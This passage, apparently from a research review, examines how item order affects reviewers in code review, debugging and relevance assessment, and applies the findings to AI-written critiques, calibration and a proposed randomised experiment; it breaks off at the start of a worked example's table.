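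For the missing break, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.346). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this defect takes less mental effort to find. A reviewer can recognise a missing break as a familiar pattern without understanding the program, but has to read the notes and compare them with the code to find the corner case. One participant who missed the corner case admitted to not reading the notes carefully enough.

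The explanation is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish that position affects the two defects differently. A rough calculation from the counts shows that the odds of finding the missing break could have been from a third lower to three times higher when it came first. That range includes the effect measured for the corner case.

The result is clearer when the defects are combined. Every participant had one defect in the first file and one in the last. Of the 50 who found exactly one, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 the one in the last. Since this compares each person with themselves, differences in skill cannot explain the gap.

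### Why the last file fared worse

The counts do not support the explanation that reviewers relaxed after finding a defect. Of the 60 people who found the defect in the first file, 43 per cent also found the one in the last, compared with 35 per cent of the 46 who missed the first. This comparison could hide some relaxation, because good reviewers are more likely to find both defects.

Time spent on each file is a more plausible explanation. The first file was visible on participants' screens for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09, a statistically significant difference. This fits attention decrement, the tendency to take less care over later items. Fregnan and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may have used up their working memory, the limited information people can hold in mind during a task, by the time they reached the last file. The experiment does not separate these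 explanations. Visibility is also a cruder measure than eye-tracking, and the first file may have been on the screen while participants were still familiarising themselves with the task.

Neither professional experience, familiarity with Java nor experience of code review predicted who would find the corner case. The analysis did not test whether position had a weaker effect on experienced reviewers.

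After the review, the researchers showed participants both defects and asked whether the position of each had affected their chance of finding it. 72.6 per cent said it had not for the corner case, and 76.4 per cent said the same for the missing break. Fregnan and colleagues see a mismatch between what developers believe influences them and what does.

Many of these denials may be correct. Moving the corner case from the last file to the first raised the share of people who found it by 25 percentage points. If the move harmed nobody, it changed the result for about a quarter of participants, and the other three-quarters were right to say that position had not mattered. No individual could know which group they were in. Asking reviewers whether order affected them is therefore a poor way to detect even a large effect, because most could accurately answer no.

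Each comment in a critique names a flaw, so a reviewer of critiques does not have to find flaws unaided. The nearest equivalent to the corner case is probably an invalid comment that sounds reasonable until someone compares it with the work. By analogy, reviewers would catch fewer such comments near the end of a long list but would still notice an obvious mistake there. They might also dismiss a valid comment near the end because they had not looked closely enough to see its point. Fregnan and colleagues' experiment gives reason to expect less accurate decisions about later comments, but no reason to expect reviewers to mostly accept or mostly reject them.

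### Comments on real code reviews

Reviewers in the experiment read invented code for a company they did not work for, so Fregnan and colleagues also examined reviews on GitHub, a website where developers store code and propose changes to it, known as pull requests. They collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Of these pull requests, 26,685 had at least one comment from a human reviewer.

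Files near the top received more comments. For pull requests with two to ten files, the correlation between a file's relative position and its number of comments was −0.203, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means comments always decrease down the list. Later rounds of review might have distorted this figure, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the code as first submitted and the comments on it, and found a correlation of −0.152.

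Alphabetical order is not random, however. Tests often come late in the list, and reviewers comment on them less. Position still mattered after the researchers accounted for test files, how much the author had changed in each file, and the number of people commenting. In their model of complete reviews, the odds that a file gets any comment fall by up to about 29 per cent from the top of the list to the bottom. Being a test file has a larger effect, lowering the odds by about 51 per cent.

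Some of the decline could be harmless. If the same mistake occurs in several files, a reviewer may comment on the first and ask the author to fix the rest. One of the researchers checked 100 pull requests and found such comments in eight, which suggests that this practice is not the main cause of the decline.

A similar but weaker pattern appears in commercial software. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) examined 9,475 reviews from IntelliJ IDEA, JetBrains's program for writing code, and found a correlation of −0.121 between file position and comments. The average review contained about 15 changed files, and reviewers commented on fewer than two of them.

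Bagirov and colleagues also calculated where the commented files would have appeared if each list had been shuffled. They scored a list 1 if its highest commented file was at the top, one half if it was second, one third if it was third, and so on. The alphabetical lists averaged 0.537 and the shuffled ones 0.491. The researchers attribute the gap to bias because, they argue, neither order depends on which files have problems. But alphabetical order may depend on it, because file names are related to content. For example, a folder called "main" comes before one called "test". Unlike Fregnan and colleagues, Bagirov and colleagues did not adjust for such differences.

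Comments are also an ambiguous measure of how carefully a reviewer read a file, because a file without any may be flawless or the reviewer may have skipped it. To learn whether position affects software quality, researchers need to know which defects reviewers missed.

### Files that later needed a fix

In *Does Order Matter?* (September 2026), Rahman, Codabux and Roy looked for those defects in each file's later history. They collected 330,343 pull requests, each with at least two files, from 182 projects. For each file, they found the next pull request that changed it. If that request included a bug fix to the file, they counted the earlier review as having missed a defect. They identified bug fixes by looking for words such as "bug", "fix" or "crash" in developers' descriptions of their changes.

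Among the files analysed, 56.7 per cent of those in first position needed a later fix, compared with 61.5 per cent of those in 30th. The analysis covered only the 756,814 files that developers had changed again, and left out files that worked and that nobody touched afterwards, so these figures do not mean that most reviewed files contain a missed defect.

The difference between positions is statistically significant but tiny. Files that needed a fix had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for those that did not. This gap is a Cohen's d of 0.044, or 4.4 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Researchers often treat 0.2 as a small effect. The correlation of 0.022 implies that position accounts for about 0.05 per cent of the variation in later fixes. With more than 750,000 files, even a difference this small is very unlikely to be chance.

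Even this small difference may not come from the order of the files. Every pull request has a first file, but only those with at least 30 files have a 30th, so comparing the two positions partly compares large requests with requests of all sizes. Request size was more strongly related to later fixes than position was. The share needing a fix was above 60 per cent in requests with two or three files, 35.1 per cent in those with ten, and above 59 per cent in those with more than 20.

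Files in different positions may also differ in other ways. Rahman and colleagues did not control for how complex a file was, how often developers changed it or how many other files depended on it, all of which help predict defects. They point out that files early in the alphabet may more often contain shared code that is prone to defects. If so, the data would understate any harm from being late in the list. Other differences could cause the data to overstate that harm.

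The measure of missed defects is uncertain as well. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 384 changes and agreed with the keyword labels at least 96 per cent of the time, so the method seems to recognise bug fixes. But a later fix may repair a defect that long predated the review, or one that nobody could have noticed at the time. Counting such fixes as missed defects would make a real effect of position look smaller.

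Differences in method help reconcile the project histories with the experiment. Fregnan and colleagues knew which defects were in the code and who had missed them, and they assigned positions at random. They found a large effect for one defect under artificial conditions. The pull requests come from real work but are only an indirect and noisy measure of what reviewers missed. They are consistent with either a modest harmful effect of late position or no effect.

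Rahman and colleagues found that files needing a later fix had 17 per cent higher odds of having received a comment during review, after accounting for the number of files. They reasonably conclude that visible activity by reviewers does not necessarily prevent defects. The comparison does not show that comments are useless, however, because reviewers may comment most on files that already look risky. Each extra file in a pull request also lowered the odds that any given file would get a comment by 8.7 per cent. If critiques compete for a reviewer's time in the same way, adding weak ones to a list could reduce the attention paid to the strong ones, though this is an inference from data on files.

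### Reviewers who leave the default order

All the studies of pull requests use a file's position in the default list. Reviewers may read the files in a different order, because they can jump to any file or open the code in another program. The same three researchers had surveyed developers about this in *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026). They received usable answers from 1,355 developers in 67 countries, most of whom reviewed code every day.

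Of the respondents, 42.4 per cent said they followed alphabetical order, the default. The other 57.6 per cent used another strategy, most often starting with the most important files or reading related files together. Only 10.2 per cent considered alphabetical order the best, and those who followed it were no more enthusiastic about it than those who did not.

In the survey, 63.9 per cent of developers gave an answer other than "no" when asked whether the order of files had ever affected their ability to find bugs, and most of these answers were "maybe". Among those who followed the alphabetical order, 42 said "yes", 337 said "maybe" and 158 said "no". About the same proportion of those who used other strategies said "yes", at 8.4 per cent.

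Some respondents described effects much like those in the experiment. One wrote that "Files starting with later letters get less attention", and others said they were tired by the time they reached the bottom. These are impressions, and developers with strong opinions about review tools may have been more willing to answer. The researchers sent invitations to more than 6,000 addresses and asked respondents to pass the survey on.

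The survey also found a problem that has little to do with fatigue. Reviewers sometimes comment on an early file and then find that a later one makes the comment irrelevant. Careful reading doesn't prevent this, because they haven't yet seen the information they need. Critiques that depend on one another could cause the same problem. For example, a critique that a summary leaves out a character's motive may look convincing until the reviewer reaches another critique pointing out where the summary explains it.

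Comment times on GitHub confirm that many reviewers do not work straight down the alphabetical list of files. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, examined 23,241 pull requests from 100 Java and Python projects. They used only the first round of review and one reviewer per request, so that people's comments could not influence one another. In 44.6 per cent of cases, the reviewer went back up the list at least once to leave a comment.

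The default order still strongly influences where reviewers start. Bouraffa and colleagues looked at where these out-of-order reviews began. When reviewers commented on three files, 77 per cent started with a file other than the alphabetically first, compared with about 67 per cent expected by chance. When they commented on ten files, only 49 per cent did so, compared with 90 per cent expected by chance. In longer reviews, people seem to begin near the top and depart from the order later. They may fall back on the list because planning their own route through many files is hard.

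The researchers tried to identify what order reviewers were following instead. Of the out-of-order reviews, 20.6 per cent went from the file with the largest change to the smallest, and 17.6 per cent started with the files most similar to the author's description of the change. Where reviewers commented on both tests and other code, 29 per cent dealt with all the tests first. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because a reviewer who comments on two files in reverse alphabetical order has about an even chance of taking the larger change first. Bouraffa and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calculate how many matches would occur by chance.

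Reviewers who left the alphabetical order commented on a slightly larger share of the files, 42.1 per cent compared with 39.0 per cent. Choosing one's own order might lead to a more thorough review, but the difference could arise without such an effect, because reviewers who comment on more files have more chances to go back up the list.

If reviewers of critiques behave similarly, they won't always read comments in the order shown on screen. An experiment that randomised the order would still correctly measure the effect of display position, but it would understate the effect of reading a comment first, because some reviewers would start with a comment other than the top one.

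### Programmers with a ranked list of suspects

Unlike alphabetical file lists, the lists from fault-localisation tools are meant to put what matters most first. These tools run a program on many tests and compare the runs that fail with those that succeed. A line of code executed mainly in failing runs gets a high suspicion score, and the tool lists the lines from most to least suspicious. Researchers often judge these tools by how high they rank the faulty line, assuming that a programmer will read down the list and recognise the fault on reaching it.

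*Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) tested that assumption on graduate students at Georgia Tech, some of whom had worked in industry. The students had up to 30 minutes for each of two tasks. In one, a version of Tetris made square blocks rise when the player tried to rotate them. In the other, a program for reading data files reported an error on a valid file. The tool displayed a suspicion score beside each line, and clicking a line opened it in the code.

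The students jumped around the list rather than working steadily down it. In 37 per cent of their moves, they jumped more than one place, and the average jump skipped ten. They also changed direction an average of 10.3 times. In a questionnaire, many said they scanned the list for a line that fitted their own theory of the fault and passed over those that seemed irrelevant. This was easier in Tetris, where they could look for words such as "rotation" or "square".

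To test whether rank mattered, Parnin and Orso studied ten more students and changed the rank of the faulty lines for some of them. They lowered the fault from 7th place to 35th in Tetris and raised it from 83rd to 16th in the other program. On Tetris, students took 12 minutes 36 seconds when the fault was ranked lower and 10 minutes 12 seconds when it was ranked higher. On the second task, they took longer when the fault was ranked higher, 18 minutes 30 seconds compared with 15 minutes 12 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant.

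Ten people are far too few to show that rank has no effect, since the skill of one or two could hide a substantial effect. The students' behaviour is better evidence that the exact rank was not crucial. Four of those whose Tetris fault had moved down the list found it by opening the line now in third place, which was in the same part of the program. They used the list to choose which part of the program to search, rather than to identify the exact faulty line.

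Ten students in the main experiment clicked on the faulty line at some point, but only one of them then stopped using the tool. The others carried on for another ten minutes on average. In position-based model terms, they had examined the right item but did not recognise that it was relevant. Ranking the fault higher would save little time if people still had to work out what was wrong with it.

Unlike a suspicious line, a critique states the problem in words. Many of the students wanted an explanation of why a line was listed. Reviewers should therefore recognise a valid critique more easily than these students recognised a fault, which could make the critique's rank matter more. If the critique is vague or the work is hard to check, reviewers may have much the same difficulty as the students. Both predictions are inferences from the debugging study.

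Students who completed neither task, however, mostly went through the lines in order and rarely skipped any. *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?*, a later paper, stresses that successful developers jumped through the list and only those who failed to fix the defect followed it line by line.

Jumping does not necessarily cause success, because a programmer who already has a good idea of the fault knows where to jump, while one with no idea has little choice but to follow the tool. If the same applies to critiques, the ranking would most influence the reviewers least able to judge the work for themselves. This is somewhat uncertain, because expertise reduced the first paper's advantage only slightly in the email to economists. But those economists were choosing what to read, and did not start with a theory that the list could help them test.

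Several students also said that they gave up on the list in the second task, where the fault was ranked 83rd, because too many of the lines they checked had no fault. They had to find the fault but did not have to use the list, just as a reviewer who has to judge a piece of work can ignore the critic and read only the work.

### When people must judge every item

Code reviewers can leave a file without a comment, and debuggers can skip a line, but relevance assessors must judge how relevant every document in a set is to a query. The order of the documents therefore cannot affect which ones they judge, but it can change the standard they apply.

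In 2013, Falk Scholer and colleagues tested whether the first documents people see set their standard for relevance. Participants began with a batch of documents that were all highly relevant, all moderately relevant or all irrelevant. Everyone then judged the same mixed batch. People who started with irrelevant documents gave higher average scores to both batches. The researchers call this threshold priming, because the early documents shift the point at which a person considers a document relevant.

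An assessor's judgment of a page can depend on the quality of the pages read before it, which is different from a simple preference for whatever comes first. If two assessors read the same moderately useful page with equal attention, the one who has just read several excellent pages may find it disappointing, while the one who has seen nothing useful may welcome it. An experiment that only compared average ratings by position could miss this effect, because moving good and bad items to the top equally often might cancel it out.

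Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking agreed more closely with expert assessors than those who did not. Scholer and colleagues recommend that assessors see documents at several levels of relevance early on, so that they form a balanced standard before judging many items.

A list of critiques sorted by quality begins with the strongest comments. If threshold priming applies there, a reviewer who has just accepted two serious criticisms may dismiss a valid but minor one as trivial. If the work is perfect, every critique is invalid, and a run of absurd comments could make a merely weak one look reasonable. Nobody has measured either effect with critiques. Both effects seem more likely when reviewers rate how helpful or serious a comment is than when they decide whether it is true, because a question such as whether a summary gives the wrong date has a yes-or-no answer.

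The Covid-19 experiments suggest this idea has a limit, since one false result near the top did not reduce trust in the accurate results below it. It may take a whole batch of poor items to shift someone's standard, or judgements about truth may be more stable than judgements about relevance.

Order can also affect whether assessors agree. In 2018, Tadele Damessie and colleagues compared two common ways of ordering documents with a new one designed to make the difference between relevant and irrelevant documents easier to see. They found that a carefully chosen order helped assessors settle on a consistent idea of relevance more quickly and increased their agreement. The effect depended on how difficult the topic was.

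Higher agreement is useful for search evaluation, where there is often no correct answer apart from what people judge to be relevant. It could be misleading for critiques, because reviewers who see the same list in the same order might all accept an invalid comment at the top. A study of critique order would therefore need to compare reviewers' decisions with an independent record of which comments are valid, as well as with each other.

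## Experiments in which people were shown AI-written critiques

Saunders and colleagues had such a record for part of their 2022 experiment, because the writers of some summaries had deliberately included a flaw. The models were far weaker than today's, but the task is close to the one in the opening example.

### Choosing from a sorted list

Each labeller received a long passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question. Labellers were asked to write as many different critiques as possible, with no time limit, and to read only as much of the passage as necessary. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one by a person answering honestly and one by the same person trying to mislead. Six labellers worked on each question, two per summary, one with help and one without.

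For the labellers who received help, the model wrote eight critiques at different levels of randomness. The researchers removed duplicates, then sorted the rest by score. These labellers could click a button to copy a critique into their answer and then edit it.

Labellers with help submitted about 50 per cent more critiques. Most of these came from the model, and labellers edited only 15.3 per cent of the model critiques they used. The people who had written the misleading summaries then checked whether the critiques of their summaries were valid and whether any named the planted flaw.

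| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Saunders and colleagues made this check because labellers might have been accepting critiques that only sounded right. The similar shares of valid critiques are reassuring, but the number of invalid ones still rose, from about 0.23 per summary without help to 0.39 with it, by a rough calculation from the table. Whether the extra valid critiques justify the extra invalid ones depends on how much harm an invalid critique does.

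Labellers were also harsher when they saw the AI critiques. They found something to criticise in 78 per cent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 per cent without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Those summaries had no planted flaws to check the criticisms against. Some of the drop probably reflects real flaws that people working alone had missed, but reading a list of criticisms might lower anyone's opinion of a summary.

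Because the researchers sorted the critiques by score, the experiment cannot show how much the order affected the results. Labellers submitted only about 1.35 critiques per misleading summary, including their own, so they must have left most of the model's critiques unused. If the unused ones were mostly near the bottom, labellers may have stopped reading, been put off by the low scores or correctly judged those critiques to be worse.

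Saunders and colleagues released data on which critiques each labeller saw and used, so anyone could calculate how often labellers used the critique at each rank. Those rates would not separate the effect of position from the effects of score and quality. Removing duplicates further complicates comparison between ranks, because only lists without duplicates had an eighth critique.

Comparing neighbouring critiques with nearly equal scores might come closer to isolating the effect of rank. If one critique scores 0.71 and the next 0.70, their order is almost arbitrary. But critiques with similar scores may also make similar points, in which case a labeller who has used the first has little reason to use the second.

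### Editing a critique that is already in the answer

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of computer code. OpenAI had trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write comments that each quote a piece of code and describe a possible bug in it. The participants were contractors who also rated answers for ChatGPT's training and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

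Contractors who had CriticGPT's help began with its comments already in their answer. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own.

In Saunders and colleagues' display, an unread critique stayed out of the labeller's answer, but in this one an unread comment stayed in. If contractors took less care towards the end of a critique, they would tend to leave late comments in place, including invalid ones. Declining attention could therefore favour the top of the list in the first display and the bottom in the second. This is an inference from the two designs, since neither study reports acceptance by position.

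Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, but more than contractors working alone. The assisted contractors evidently removed some of the model's mistakes and left others in.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave supposedly flawless answers a similarly low rating only 6 per cent of the time. Much of the gap may come from real errors, but the comparison had no independent record of them, so the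 24 per cent could include cases in which a wrong critique persuaded the person. That figure also covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, which may have been worse to begin with.

### Why longer critiques contained more invented bugs

McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of CriticGPT's critiques. The system generated 28 candidate critiques and scored each with a model trained to predict contractors' ratings. It then added a bonus for every piece of code a critique quoted and chose the one with the highest total. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which were more comprehensive but more likely to include an invented bug or a trivial complaint.

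Part of this is arithmetic, because the contractors rated whether a critique contained any such comment, and each extra comment is another chance of one. If every comment independently has a 20 per cent chance of describing an invented bug, a critique with two comments has a 36 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a critique with five has a 67 per cent chance. The extra comments may also be worse if the critic has already used its best ones.

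Recent results suggest longer lists do not always contain a larger share of bad comments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested systems that criticise scientific papers. An AI judge counted how many criticisms were correct, significant and well supported. One system built on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote an average of 4.7 criticisms per paper, of which 71 per cent met this standard. Another system using the same model wrote 18.6, of which 58 per cent met it. But when the researchers let GPT-5.4 write up to 15 criticisms instead of five, its average rose from 3.6 to 7.4 and the share meeting the standard stayed at about 95 per cent. GPT-5.4 seems to have stopped when it ran out of good points, whereas CriticGPT's bonus rewarded length directly.

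### How often recent AI critiques are valid

In the main part of their study, Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could read each paper's supplementary files and code. The scientists spent 469 hours rating and had to judge every criticism, so they could not stop at the first good one.

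| Reviewer | Criticisms rated | Correct, averaged over papers |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 1,139 | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 475 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 460 | 81.9% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 833 | 79.1% |

After rating the criticisms, the scientists chose the best and worst human reviewers. All three models were significantly less accurate than the best reviewers, and none differed significantly from the worst. The models' correct criticisms were more important on average than those of the best human reviewers, perhaps partly because each model was limited to five criticisms per paper.

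Overall, the scientists marked about 15 per cent of the AI criticisms as incorrect. To count as correct, a criticism had to be both true and clearly stated, and the scientists were told to reject it if they had the slightest doubt. The rating form showed which reviews came from an AI, so opinions about AI could have influenced the ratings.

Experts often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. When two scientists rated the same AI criticism, they gave the same answer 87.6 per cent of the time, but such agreement is easy to reach when most criticisms are correct. A rough calculation from the published agreement statistics suggests that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only a little over half the time.

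The scientists' comments help explain the disagreement. The most common complaint, made in 54 of the 260 comments about weaknesses, was that the AI did not know the field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the detail was missing but considered the criticism irrelevant, because physicists at the CERN laboratory normally keep such information internal. Another scientist could reasonably have called the criticism valid.

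Other mistakes were factual. In 37 comments, scientists complained that the AI had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that an air pollution study had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction in an equation and several lines of text. The bias is real, so the criticism would sound convincing to someone who knew the subject but had not read that part of the paper. A reviewer who trusted the top of a list could easily accept a comment like this.

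Kim and colleagues told the AI models to put their most significant criticisms first, so the scientists' ratings cannot isolate the effect of order either.

### What programmers do with AI comments

Many programmers now receive AI comments on their code at work, which provides far more data than any experiment. Reported acceptance rates vary so much that they are hard to interpret. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a security review tool that ran for a week in two of a company's production lines. In one, developers accepted 84 per cent of its comments on C and C++ code and 71 per cent of those on Java. But *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers on GitHub acted on only 0.9 to 19.2 per cent of comments from four AI tools, compared with 60 per cent of human comments in the same projects.

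Differences between tools and projects explain some of this variation. The rates were 0.9 and 4.2 per cent for the two GitHub tools that commented on whole files, and 6.5 and 19.2 per cent for the two that commented on particular blocks of code. About 40 per cent of comments from the most widely used tool contained no specific suggestion, so developers had nothing to accept.

The studies also measure different things. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* compared the code under review with the version that developers finally adopted and used language models to decide whether the changes dealt with the comment. Other studies count a comment as resolved when someone closes the discussion. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) reports that developers at the company Beko resolved 73.8 per cent of automated comments by that measure, but stresses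 that closing a discussion does not show that anyone fixed the problem. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a resolution rate of nearly 40 per cent for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against the company's written guidelines.

None of these rates measures whether the comments were correct. A developer may close a discussion because the comment is wrong, or ignore a correct comment because the problem is too small to fix.

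The largest of these studies, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), collected 54,713 comments by three AI tools on 341 GitHub projects and tried to explain which ones developers act on. Developers resolved about 71 per cent of the comments. They were most likely to act on those that included a suggested code change, and less likely to act on long or complex ones. The analysis considered a comment's length, clarity, relevance and type of explanation, but not its position.

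Developers left 15,652 comments unresolved, and only 1,056 of these received a reply. In a sample of these discussions, the most common reasons were that the AI's suggestion was wrong or that the developer had written the code that way on purpose. For the other 14,596 comments, the record does not show whether anyone read them. A missing click in a search log presents the same problem. Adding each comment's position to the analysis would not solve it, because the tool might put its weakest comments last.

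Good writing may also lead people to accept invalid comments. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025), people ranked AI-written comments above human ones, including human comments that the person asking for the review had accepted. They were told to judge only the content and ignore style, but according to the study, smoother wording might still have influenced the rankings. To avoid a similar problem, an experiment on order would need valid and invalid comments that are equally well written.

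### Seeing the AI's opinion first

Two studies varied when people saw the AI's opinion, rather than the order of comments within a list. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment in which developers reviewed code with an AI assistant that either summarised the changes and pointed out possible concerns before they began, or waited for their questions. The study reports that waiting let developers examine all the code without unconsciously depending on the AI's first hints. It collected evidence on how developers experienced each mode, which does not establish that they missed fewer defects when the assistant waited.

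In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied 278 people in the United States who were deciding whether to buy products for a friend. The four products were a camera, a dog lead, a changing table and bin bags. Everyone first saw a product's description, and was then randomly assigned to see an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after actual reviews. After each stage, they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it. The researchers made some summaries positive and others negative by changing the wording of real ones from Amazon.

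AI summaries had more influence when people saw them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. This does not fit Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction that people who update their judgement after each piece of information will give most weight to the latest. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summaries sometimes influenced them more, so asking people what influenced them may be no more reliable here than it was with code reviewers.

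By analogy, an AI critique might influence reviewers more if they see it before reading the work. Negative summaries also had a larger effect than positive ones, and critiques are nearly always negative. But camera preferences can't be right or wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing the AI first made people's judgements worse. It also compared two different sources, whereas the comments in a ranked list all come from the same critic.

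### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomised the order of AI critiques and measured which ones people accept. Researchers could do this by changing the display in Saunders and colleagues' task and using summaries with planted flaws and comments whose validity is easy to establish. A valid comment might name a planted flaw, and an invalid one might claim that the summary omits a fact it plainly includes. This would avoid most of the disagreements that arose among the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study. McAleese and colleagues also found that contractors comparing critiques agreed more when they had a description of a known bug.

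A computer would shuffle the comments separately for each reviewer, so differences in quality could not explain why they accepted more of the comments at the top.

Only half the reviewers would see the critic's scores. Those reviewers would soon notice that a comment scored 0.3 sometimes appeared above one scored 0.9. Their decisions would show how much position matters when people have a better guide to quality than position, but not how they treat a list they believe is sorted. The reviewers without scores might assume that the best comments came first. Telling some of them that the order was random would show how much of the effect of position depends on that assumption.

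The researchers would also need to record how long each reviewer looked at each comment. They could do this cheaply by keeping each comment folded until the reviewer opens it, but the extra click might discourage people from reading further. An eye tracker would interfere less but would make a large study expensive.

The most important result would be how often people accept invalid comments at different ranks. Suppose they accept 30 per cent of invalid comments at the top of the list and 20 per cent lower down. The number of judgements needed at each of the two places is approximately

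n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.3 and 0.2, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 judgements in each arm. Halving the difference, with rates of 0.25 and 0.2, raises this to about 1,090. Testing whether displaying scores removes a ten-point effect would take about 580 judgements in each of four groups, because the test compares two differences.

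These figures assume that every judgement is independent. If each reviewer contributes several, a few people who accept almost everything could distort the result. The usual adjustment multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With five judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the study would need about 406 judgements from 82 people in each arm. Having each person judge invalid comments at both high and low ranks would offset some of this increase, because it compares people with themselves.

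The share of invalid comments also affects how many lists a study needs. If 15 per cent are invalid, as in Kim and colleagues' study, about 15 per cent of shuffled lists will have an invalid comment at the top, so collecting 290 judgements of invalid top comments would take more than 1,900 lists. Making half the comments invalid would reduce this to about 580, but reviewers who kept finding mistakes might become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work. The smaller study could therefore underestimate how often people accept invalid comments from a critic that is usually right.

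## What happens when the critic ranks badly or reports wrong confidence

A critic can mislead a reviewer by ranking its comments badly or by giving them wrong confidence scores. When the comments are in the right order, wrong scores harm only the people or programs that use them. A bad order puts invalid comments near the top, where people read most and may judge least strictly.

### Right order, wrong scores

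Researchers often measure ranking quality with AUROC, which for critiques is the chance that a randomly chosen valid critique scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can inflate all its confidence scores equally without changing its AUROC. Expected calibration error is a common measure of calibration. To calculate it, researchers group claims with similar confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of claims that are correct, and average the gaps, weighting larger groups more.

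Suppose a critic gives half its comments a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.7. In the first group 60 per cent are valid, and in the second 20 per cent. The order is useful, because comments in the first group are three times as likely to be valid. But the scores are too high by 0.3 and 0.5, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 0.4. This doesn't affect a reviewer who uses only the order, but one who accepts every comment scored 0.9 will expect one in ten to be invalid when four in ten are.

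This kind of error matters in practice when an interface uses a cut-off. An interface might hide comments that score below 0.5, so that reviewers see only those more likely to be valid than not. With accurate scores of 0.6 and 0.2, it would hide the second group. With the inflated scores, it would hide nothing. If the critic instead gave scores of 0.3 and 0.1, the interface would hide both groups.

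*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) examines a similar risk in models' ratings of their own code. It measures how often insecure code would escape a security review because the model gave it a confidence score of at least 0.8. The calibration error was about 0.25 for Gemini-2.0-Flash and between 0.41 and 0.48 for the other two models.

If a critic ranks well but reports the wrong confidence, rescaling can sometimes correct its scores. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts each score into a probability of being correct. The curve normally rises steadily, so it changes the scores but not their order, and it cannot fix a bad ranking. Platt scaling does not always improve calibration either. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) notes that earlier research found it ineffective for program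 repair. The study suggests that a single score for a whole revision hides uncertainty about the few edits that matter.

A critic's calibration can also change even when the critic stays the same. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written code patches at three levels of effort. They classified 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct, mainly using tests stricter than the usual ones. Across all nine combinations of model and effort level, the models rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews and correct patches in 27 of 315, so about 88 per cent of rejections were right.

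But most patches in this sample were wrong. Shen and colleagues put the share of wrong patches at about 17 per cent among those for the same software that pass the usual tests. If the models rejected wrong patches and correct patches there at the same rates as in this sample, only about half of their rejections would be right. A confidence of 0.88 in a rejection would be accurate in the experiment but far too high in ordinary work. AUROC would not change, because it compares wrong patches with correct ones, however many there are of each.

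### A worked example with five critiques

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A critic writes five critiques, two of them valid. Reviewers always examine the first critique, and examine the second to fifth with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. They accept 80 per cent of the valid critiques they examine, whatever the rank. Because they trust the ranking, they accept 30 per cent of the invalid critiques they examine when ranked first, 20 per cent when ranked second and 10 per cent when ranked lower. Multiplying the probability that reviewers examine a critique by the probability that they then accept it gives the following values.

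| Rank | Chance of examination | Chance of accepting a valid critique | Chance of accepting an invalid critique |
|---|---|---|---|
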